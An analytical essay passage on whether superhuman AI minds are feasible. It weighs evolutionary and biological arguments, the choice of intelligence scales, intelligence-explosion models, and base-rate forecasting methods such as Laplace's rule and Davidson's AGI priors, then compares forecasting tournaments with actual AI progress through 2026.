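Even if we are at the minimum, we can't infer from that how far away the maximum is. The first species to cross the threshold for civilisation will probably be just above it whether the limit is slightly higher or a million times higher, so the likelihood ratio between those hypotheses is about 1. The first three steps do undermine one reason for placing us at the top, the idea that evolution kept improving minds until it could go no further. The rest of the argument depends on the fourth step, which is a claim about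 prior probabilities.

### Twice the speed or half the time

The fourth step relies on something like the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them. If human intelligence could lie anywhere between zero and the maximum, it seems unlikely to lie in the top 1% of the range.

But "the top 1%" depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose all we know is that the best possible mind solves problems between 1 and 1 million times as fast as a person does. The table shows how likely it is to be less than twice as fast as a person, for three ways of spreading our belief evenly, and then for a range that stops at 100.

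| Belief spread evenly over | Range up to 1 million | Range up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 in a million | 1% |
| The logarithm of speed | 5% | 15% |
| Time taken per problem | 50% | 51% |

Whether it would be a coincidence for humans to be near the limit depends on whether we think in terms of speed or time, even though a mind that is twice as fast is the same mind as one that takes half the time. It would be an astonishing coincidence in terms of speed, but as likely as not in terms of time. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand drew attention to this kind of problem in 1889, when he showed that the chance of a "random" chord of a circle exceeding a certain length could be 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how one chooses the chord.

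Nobody has a scale for intelligence that would show whether human minds are near the upper limit. IQ scores rank people against one another, so someone with an IQ of 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Computing hardware is easy to measure, but Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

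Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, but this too depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points a player gains multiplies the ratio of their expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not require assigning probabilities to every possible level of capability. He knows of no reason why the difficulty of building minds should rise sharply just above the human level, and he thinks specific irregularities are improbable without evidence for them. This version is more careful because it concerns the levels just above ours rather than a distant maximum. But whether a curve rises "sharply" also depends on the scale, and the argument relies on the claim that no reason for such a rise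 is known.

### What limits a brain

A stronger argument rests on particular constraints that limited brains and that engineers can avoid. Those constraints explain why evolution would have stopped short of what is possible, so the argument doesn't require a probability distribution over levels of intelligence.

Evolution's failure to produce something can also be a warning. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg propose testing any supposed human enhancement by asking why we have not already evolved that way. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* summarises the good answers, which include that the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time, or that evolution selects for different things than we value. The main constraints on brains pass this test to different degrees.

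The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and our ancestors had to find the food to supply it. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Engineers can therefore power far more computation than any animal could, even though computers are still much less energy-efficient than brains.

More computation is useful only if it improves thinking. Yudkowsky finds some evidence that it does in the growth of our ancestors' brains. If extra thinking had quickly stopped being worthwhile, more efficient neural circuits would have led to smaller brains, just as people whose homes are already bright enough use less electricity when they switch to more efficient bulbs. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So better thinking continued to benefit our ancestors for much of the way up to our level, although their brain growth can't show what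 happens above that level.

A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. *The Problem*, a statement by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that this limited the evolution of larger brains, whereas developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. Yudkowsky is less sure that the birth canal is what kept human brains from growing larger. Many people with above-average heads were born without their mothers dying, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Larger skulls alone might not have made humans much more intelligent. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, so it accounts for at most 9% of the variation in IQ, and some of that may come from childhood nutrition or disease.

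The Neanderthals also complicate the idea that civilisation interrupted evolution while intelligence was still rising. Selection for larger brains seems to have weakened before farming began. That could mean intelligence was approaching a limit, or only that greater intelligence no longer led to more children.

**Signal speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and *Plenty of Room Above Us* puts the speed of signals in machines at about four million times that. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not build a brain from metal and silicon, so this constraint easily passes Bostrom and Sandberg's test. It supports the view that faster minds are feasible, provided that someone can build a mind in such hardware at all. A machine that thought exactly as a person does but a thousand times faster could do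 a thousand years of thinking in a year, even if no mind could think better thoughts than ours.

Such a machine might still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky likewise expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and he does not count sped-up humans as superintelligent.

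Human brains evolved largely for making simple tools and outwitting other people, with little selection for the abstract reasoning that science requires, and most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. This is good evidence that a better design is possible for abstract reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how much better a mind could be at other tasks, since we may be much closer to the limit at those evolution did select for, such as recognising faces.

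These constraints explain why brains might fall short, but they can also make it more plausible that brains have a ceiling. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asks whether the laws of thermodynamics limit all intelligence based on neurons, in birds and porpoises as well as people. If they do, humans could be close to the best that neurons can achieve without that being a coincidence, but machines would not necessarily face the same limit. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes this point in reply to the writers Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel, who had cited the trade-offs in biological brains as a reason to be sceptical about superhuman AI.

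### One person in a quadrillion

Another way to look for minds above ours is to study the most able people. Psychologists usually describe ability in standard deviations, which measure how widely people spread around the average, and IQ tests set one standard deviation at 15 points. If ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), we can calculate how many of the world's 8 billion people to expect beyond each level.

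| Standard deviations above average | IQ | Expected number of people at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 175 | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 220 | 0.000005 |

We would need about 1.6 quadrillion people, or 200,000 Earths, to expect one person at +8 standard deviations. If human biology allows such people at this rate, the chance that none are alive today is 99.9995%. If biology rules them out, the chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio is 1.000005 to 1, so the fact that nobody has met a +8 mind is almost no evidence that one is impossible or infeasible.

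The bell curve isn't evidence that a very capable mind is feasible either. Psychologists design IQ scores to follow it, and they can only check the fit where there are enough people to test. A curve that is accurate in the middle can be badly wrong at the extremes, as height shows. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall, more than 13 standard deviations above the average for American men. A bell curve would make men that tall too rare to expect even one, but Wadlow's pituitary gland produced too much growth hormone, which plays no part in ordinary differences in height. He needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. Extreme intelligence could likewise be more common than the curve implies, or impossible, or achievable only with terrible side effects.

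Actual people are better evidence than the curve. Yudkowsky uses the mathematician John von Neumann to represent the far end of the human range, because so many of his brilliant contemporaries were in awe of him. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated "a species superior to that of man". Whatever von Neumann's IQ was, his existence shows that a mind this capable is possible without a much larger brain or a special supply of energy, so any upper limit must be at or above his level.

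Von Neumann's existence is much weaker evidence about minds above his own level, and it doesn't show that anyone could produce another mind like his on purpose. Even if engineers could, the results might disappoint. Yudkowsky describes, without endorsing it, a scenario in which researchers build machines as able as von Neumann, but the machines achieve less than he did because people have already made the easy discoveries. In this scenario, millions of the machines accomplish only slightly more than one, and hiring humans is cheaper.

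### Ten thousand coin tosses

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu used genetics to argue that humans could be far more intelligent than von Neumann. Thousands of genetic variants each seem to have a tiny effect on intelligence, and these effects mostly just add up. Hsu estimated that someone with the favourable version of every variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average.

We can derive a number like this from a simplified model in which a person's genes are 10,000 fair coin tosses and each head adds the same small amount to intelligence. The average person has 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is half the square root of 10,000, or 50. Someone with 10,000 heads is therefore 100 standard deviations above average. The chance of this occurring naturally is about 1 in 10^3010, so even a planet with quadrillions of people would never produce such a person.

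But a genetic engineer wouldn't have to rely on chance. To turn an average embryo into a +8 person in this model, the engineer would have to change 400 of its 5,000 tails to heads. Selective breeding offers some evidence that populations contain far more potential than any individual displays. Researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for high oil content in 1896, and after about a hundred generations they had raised it from around 5% to around 20%, well outside the original range.

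If so many improvements were available, selection on each one may have been too weak for evolution to have made them already. Each head in the model is worth a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Suppose an extra standard deviation of intelligence gave our ancestors 5% more surviving children, so that one head gave them 0.1% more. By Yudkowsky's formula, a new variant with that advantage would take about 26,000 generations, or more than 600,000 years, to spread through 500,000 people. Most such variants would die out by chance long before then.

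The weakest point in Hsu's argument is how far it extrapolates. Almost everyone in the model has between 4,700 and 5,300 heads, so data from living people can show that the effects add up within that range but not that they still do at 10,000. Genes that interact only slightly in ordinary combinations might interact strongly in extreme ones. For instance, a variant that makes neurons a little more excitable might help on its own, while thousands of such variants together might cause seizures. Some variants may also be rare because they harm health or fertility and so were selected against.

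These objections are much stronger against +100 than against +8, which is only slightly beyond the most intelligent people alive today. Even +8 would require geneticists to identify hundreds of variants that cause differences in intelligence, rather than merely correlate with them, and to edit them all safely. Hsu himself doubted whether IQ scores mean anything at +100. No test could measure such a person's intelligence, and the model's units are just a count of genes.

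### Two arguments for a ceiling

Some people think there is a ceiling at about the human level and that it isn't a coincidence. Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that natural selection can never produce minds much better than ours.

Miles describes two ceilings on intelligence. The first applies to animals without language. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, so their groups are stable only if they stay small. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while chimpanzee and bonobo groups rarely exceed a hundred. Advanced thought requires large groups with a division of labour, so most species never develop it. Language allowed humans to pass this ceiling, but they reached a second once shared ideas could hold thousands of strangers together. Miles argues that culture then replaced genes as the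 basis of group life, and natural selection stopped raising intelligence. Miles concludes that any aliens should also have an average IQ of about 100, however advanced their technology.

The second ceiling is hard to defend as a universal law. Natural selection continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children people have, and culture doesn't prevent that. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread after people began keeping cattle. It is also unclear why every species should reach the threshold for language with the same reasoning ability, since aliens might need much larger brains than ours before they start to talk.

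Even if Miles is right, the ceiling would apply only to minds that evolve naturally, and engineers could go beyond it. Miles's view also supports part of the coincidence argument. If evolution stops improving minds as soon as a species becomes capable of civilisation, every civilisation will begin near the minimum level needed for it, whatever physics allows.

A different argument for an upper limit would apply to machines too. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. In the LessWrong thread *why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod suggests that human minds are universal in a similar way. Given enough time, and notes and computers to extend our memory, we can perhaps understand anything any mind can. If so, a machine could be faster than us or do more at once, but it could never differ from us the way we differ from chimpanzees.

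One reply in the thread asks at what IQ a person becomes universal, meaning able to understand any idea given enough time. It would be strange if someone ten points below that level could never understand some ideas, while a higher IQ only saved time. Another reply asks whether a chimp looking at an ant could have made the same argument shortly before humans took over the world.

The outcome of this dispute doesn't matter much for feasibility. DragonGod accepts that an AI might quickly solve problems that would take human scientists centuries. A mind that can do in one year what would take us 500 makes many things feasible that weren't before, even if we could have understood them eventually.

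### Growth far beyond the human level

Defenders of superintelligence often predict that machines will soon become far more intelligent than people, because each generation will design a better one. Thorstad mainly argues against the version of this prediction in which self-improving machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad is willing to assume that machines can approach human intelligence, and grants that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only slightly beyond what we know.

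Rapid growth is hard to sustain. Good ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Circuits are also approaching physical limits, since transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

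Thorstad finds the opposing arguments too weak to overcome these obstacles. Chalmers expects more intelligent designers to produce proportionately more intelligent machines. As evidence, he says Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than the average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were most plentiful, so his success can't show that the relationship will last. It is also unclear whether Turing's advantage was small, or whether it was an advantage in intelligence, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer.

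Bostrom's argument is more mathematical. He sets the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equal to

optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. Let the machine do the work itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In the version that Thorstad discusses, it increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

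Bostrom supports the assumption that recalcitrance falls by noting that computer capacity has doubled about every 18 months, and supposing that this took roughly constant effort. Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the effort was not constant and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

The second answer matters much more than the first. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew by a factor of about 3 million. The last doubling therefore added about 3 million times as many transistors as the first and took 18 times the effort. Whether progress became easier or harder depends on what counts as a unit of intelligence.

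| Unit of intelligence | Effort per extra unit, 1971 to 2014 | Growth if the trend continues and effort is proportional to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One transistor | Fell about 165,000-fold | Faster than exponential |
| One doubling of transistors | Rose 18-fold | Eventually slows down |

Whether the history of chip-making predicts an explosion or a slowdown thus depends on which scale is used. Thorstad is right that Bostrom must say which notion of intelligence he means and why it should track hardware so closely, but the case for diminishing returns also depends on a choice of scale.

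Yudkowsky prefers evidence from evolution. He points out that the evolution of modern humans from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as the evolution of *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative. If each improvement in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, progress should have slowed. He admits that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over this period, which could have hidden some increase in difficulty. And since no hominid became more intelligent than modern humans, the fossil record cannot show whether further improvement is harder.

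## Can base rates tell us whether an unprecedented mind will be built?

People have been trying to build human-level minds for about 70 years, and they have attempted many other things that once looked just as ambitious. Some forecasters therefore set aside arguments from evolution and physics and ask how often similar projects succeed. Their question is close to the definition of feasibility, which concerns the chance of success when someone tries, but it is hard to decide which projects are similar.

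### Starting from similar cases

Reference class forecasting starts from how often similar past cases turned out a certain way. Psychologists call this the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case itself. Daniel Kahneman liked to illustrate the difference with a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

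Base rates work best for events that happen repeatedly. Suppose 5% of 10,000 similar drivers have an accident in a year. If the risk stays the same, chance will typically move that figure by only about 0.2 percentage points, so an insurer can set next year's premiums without knowing why anyone crashed. With ten drivers, chance would typically move the figure by about 7 points.

Every driver also belongs to many classes. A 40-year-old may live in a city and own a sports car, and each of these groups has a different accident rate. Using all the details at once doesn't help, because the class eventually shrinks to a single driver with no record to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every major account of probability, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. His remedy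 is to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. There is one chance of an accident given that the driver is 40 and another given that the driver owns a sports car, but there need not be a single correct unconditional chance.

Building a human-level mind belongs to many classes too. The next table shows four of them, with each one's rate extended over the 16 years from 2020 to 2036.

| Class | Record | Rate per year | Chance within 16 years |
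|---|---|---|---|
| Changes as large as farming and industrialisation | Two in about 12,000 years | 1 in 6,000 | 0.3% |
| Research aimed at human-level AI | None in 64 years (1956 to 2020) | 0 | 0% |
| Machines that copy a natural ability, such as flight | One after 104 years (from George Cayley's first design for a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799 to the Wright brothers) | 1 in 104 | 14% |
| Crash programmes by a rich government, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing | Two in 11 years of work | 2 in 11 | 96% |

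All four descriptions are reasonable, and the answers run from 0% to 96%. The zero can't be right, since the same reasoning would rule out doing anything for the first time. The 96% isn't trustworthy because it relies on the bomb and the Moon landing, which people remember because they succeeded. Adding fusion power, which governments have funded for about 70 years without getting a commercial power station, lowers the rate to 2 in 81 and the chance to 33%.

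### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate a chance from a short record, even one with no successes in it. His own example was whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability, q, and that before the first attempt every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. We can derive the result without calculus:

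1. Draw q at random between 0 and 1. For each attempt, draw another random number from the same range, and count the attempt as a success if its number is lower than q. Each attempt then succeeds with probability q, as it should.
2. The first n attempts all fail only if q is the lowest of n + 1 random numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of this is 1/(n + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance that the first n + 1 attempts all fail is 1/(n + 2).
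4. Once n attempts have failed, the chance that the next one also fails is therefore 1/(n + 2) divided by 1/(n + 1), or (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The chance that the next attempt succeeds is what remains:

1/(n + 2).

In 2021 Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this rule as the starting point for a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Each calendar year counts as one attempt, beginning in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

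65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson did not accept this figure, because the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Anyone who used it in 1956 would have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years, and would have given 64 straight failures a 1 in 65 chance. Statisticians also often represent complete ignorance with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of q near 0 and 1 than Laplace's rule does, and roughly halves the estimate for 2036.

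### One success in 300

Laplace's rule gives the same answers as adding two imaginary attempts to the record, one a success and the other a failure. After n real failures there is then one success in n + 2 attempts. Davidson kept the one "virtual success" but allowed the number of virtual failures to vary. With 299 of them, the first real attempt has a probability of 1/300, and after n failures the next has a probability of

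1/(300 + n).

After 64 failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/364. The chance of 16 further failures is 363/379, or about 96%, so the chance of at least one success in those trials is about 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule for the same record. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Chance given to the first year | Time for an even chance of success, as judged in 1956 | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
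|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% |
| 1/50 | About 50 years | 12% |
| 1/100 | About 100 years | 9% |
| 1/300 | About 300 years | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | About 1,000 years | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | About 3,000 years | 0.5% |

The starting estimate affects the result far more than the record of failure does. Someone who began with 1/300 and had seen no failures would have put the chance of AGI in the next 16 years at 5.1%. Sixty-four years of failure lower this only to 4.2%. So, as Davidson pointed out, an estimate much below 5% requires having believed, before anyone tried, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

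Davidson chose the starting point by asking what value would be reasonable for several classes that include AGI, such as technologies that transform work and society. On that basis, Davidson preferred values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and considered anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 hard to justify. Davidson also sometimes adjusted the inputs when they gave a final probability that seemed unreasonable. This is a sensible way to make one's beliefs consistent, but it means the final probability partly depends on what Davidson already considered reasonable.

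One of the classes was "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build". Putting human-level minds in this class assumes that they are feasible, so the resulting rate can help predict when they will arrive but can't show that they are feasible. Davidson separately set aside a 10% or 20% chance that AGI is impossible, based on intuition, not on a count of past projects.

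### Are years really attempts?

One objection is that each year of research builds on the last, unlike successive rolls of a die. If a bridge takes six years to build, the first five count as failures under Laplace's rule. The rule then gives the sixth year a 1 in 7 chance of success, lower than it gave any earlier year, even though the bridge is nearly complete.

Davidson replied that the attempts need not be literal, because the same mathematics can describe a spread of belief over the total effort that AGI will require. A differently shaped spread would give similar results, since the inputs matter more than the shape. Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to reach several goals, either in any order or one after another. These models gave AGI a lower probability in the early decades but about the same probability by 2036.

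This defends the arithmetic, but most people would rather look at direct evidence about the case at hand. Davidson deliberately left such evidence out. The forecast was what someone might predict if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and been told each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had succeeded. It was meant as a prior, to which people could add whatever else they knew.

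Years also differ in how much work they contain, since AI research used far more people and computers in 2020 than in 1956. Davidson therefore made two more versions. One defines an attempt as a given percentage increase in total researcher-years, and the other as a given percentage increase in the computation used to develop the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more of these attempts would fit into the years before 2036. The table shows Davidson's results for that date.

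| What counts as an attempt | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his central estimate, Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Applying those weights to the central column gives 8%. The full calculation also gave 8%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. The central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Davidson set the weights by intuition and invited readers to try their own.

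### Is any class suitable?

Forecasters who like base rates seldom treat them as the final answer. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites a 1993 essay in which Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that, given equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate. Freitas-Groff also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. The evidence for this comes mostly from politics. Tetlock and colleagues used the term "superforecasters" for the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

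Critics often complain that the method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some of the many possible classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Yudkowsky has complained that people use the outside view to end arguments, but Freitas-Groff would have them use it as a starting point.

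Freitas-Groff's estimates of the danger from superhuman AI show how much the choice of reference class can matter, though they don't address the chance that anyone will build it. When a much more capable species appears, a weighted average of 6.7% of other species go extinct. For known threats to humanity such as asteroids and supernovas, the average chance of human extinction over 50 years is 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. Using past inventions that seemed threatening gives about 4%, but that figure depends heavily on the prior because no invention has wiped out humanity, and nobody would be here to record one that had. Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction from AGI by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

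The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think exercises like this are worthless for setting policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their publication AI as Normal Technology, they place forecasts on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind past events. Coin tosses are at one end. For car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are further along. Tetlock has defended base rates even there, noting that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction from AI far beyond any of these. They think the proposed comparisons, such as animal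 extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments imposing burdens on people based on numbers that nobody can justify to a sceptic, not to such forecasts as an academic activity. Freitas-Groff calls the estimates rough and encourages readers to adjust them. On feasibility, the earlier table supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a method that can give either 0.3% or 96% cannot settle whether human-level minds are feasible. The method can still expose overconfidence, since a record of a few dozen ambitious projects cannot justify putting the chance of success at one in a billion.

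Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters' track records don't help us judge their forecasts of very improbable events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. The usual scoring methods would need between about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to identify the better one reliably. This problem is serious for estimates of extinction risk but much less serious for predictions about what engineers can build, because forecasters can predict specific achievements a few years ahead, often with probabilities well above 1%, and then find out whether they were right.

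### How forecasters did on AI

The best test of this kind began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They tried to persuade one another and made forecasts on 172 questions. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI results that occurred.

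| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result alone only a 2.3% chance. Their forecasts would have implied odds of about 32,000 to 1 against all four results if the results had been independent, but faster progress in general makes each of them more likely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, also found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated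 progress on tests such as MATH.

These participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So a rule such as "technology moves faster than people expect" would have improved their AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse.

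Individual forecasters also did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm. Extending a trend is a way of using a base rate, with the recent past of the same quantity as the reference class. The institute cautions that this method did better than expert judgement partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

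Forecasts made at the start of 2025 for the end of that year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks and finds that two forecasts were nearly exact and two were fairly close. On the fifth, a test of computer hacking called Cybench, AI scored 20 percentage points higher than the median forecast. Some respondents had expected the test to be hard and had not extended the existing trend.

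In 2026 progress was again much faster than forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round of questions from April and May 2026. One question used a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Benjamin Todd, a panel member, later compared forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which is the source for the two test scores in the table. Todd had been more optimistic about those scores than most of the panel.

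| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software task completed 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
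| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% (median expert and superforecaster) | OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026 |

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the most optimistic quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, well above the median forecast. Todd found that AI company leaders were almost the only group who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

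Todd attributes part of the error to uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the new pace would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. Extending a trend therefore involves a reference class problem too, because the forecaster must decide how much of the past to count.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

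The last question in the table shows how a good forecaster uses a base rate and when he abandons it. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who helps run the panel, explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one.

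The interviewer suggested a rate of one solution every 25 years, since mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prize, with an average age of perhaps 100 years. One solution in seven problems over 25 years is a rate of 1 in 175 per problem per year, which gives a 16% chance that at least one of the six remaining problems will be solved from 2026 to 2030. Using 100 years instead gives a 4% chance. Both figures cover solutions found with or without AI.

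Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was 40%. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. This remark influenced Mayland most, though he had to judge whether it was hype. About 20 months after the remark, a rival company solved one. The result favours Mayland's 40% over the panel's 20% by only 2 to 1, which is weak evidence that he had the better method. It is stronger evidence against the views of AI researchers in general. Todd reports that when over 1,000 of them answered a survey in December 2024, their median estimate for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own forecast had been a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

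Some low forecasts may still count as correct. The panel's question requires the Clay institute to accept the solution, which it will do only at least two years after publication. Mayland had given 2% for 2027, mainly for this reason. Forecasts like that reflected the prize's rules and should not count as evidence that the forecasters underestimated AI.

### Testing the machines directly

By late 2026, AI's results had shown that it can do original mathematics, so nobody needed a base rate to answer that question. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reports a bitter dispute over credit with the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on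 the problem for about a year and accuse OpenAI of racing to beat them. In the previous year AI had also contributed substantially to solving dozens of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Todd notes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Top scores have also kept rising on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, who also forecast AI progress.

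One piece of evidence screens off another when, once we have the first, the second should no longer affect what we believe. Suppose 90% of cars of a certain model start on cold mornings. Before we turn the key, that figure helps us predict whether the car will start. Once the engine is running, the figure is irrelevant to whether the car started, though it may still help us predict what will happen next winter.

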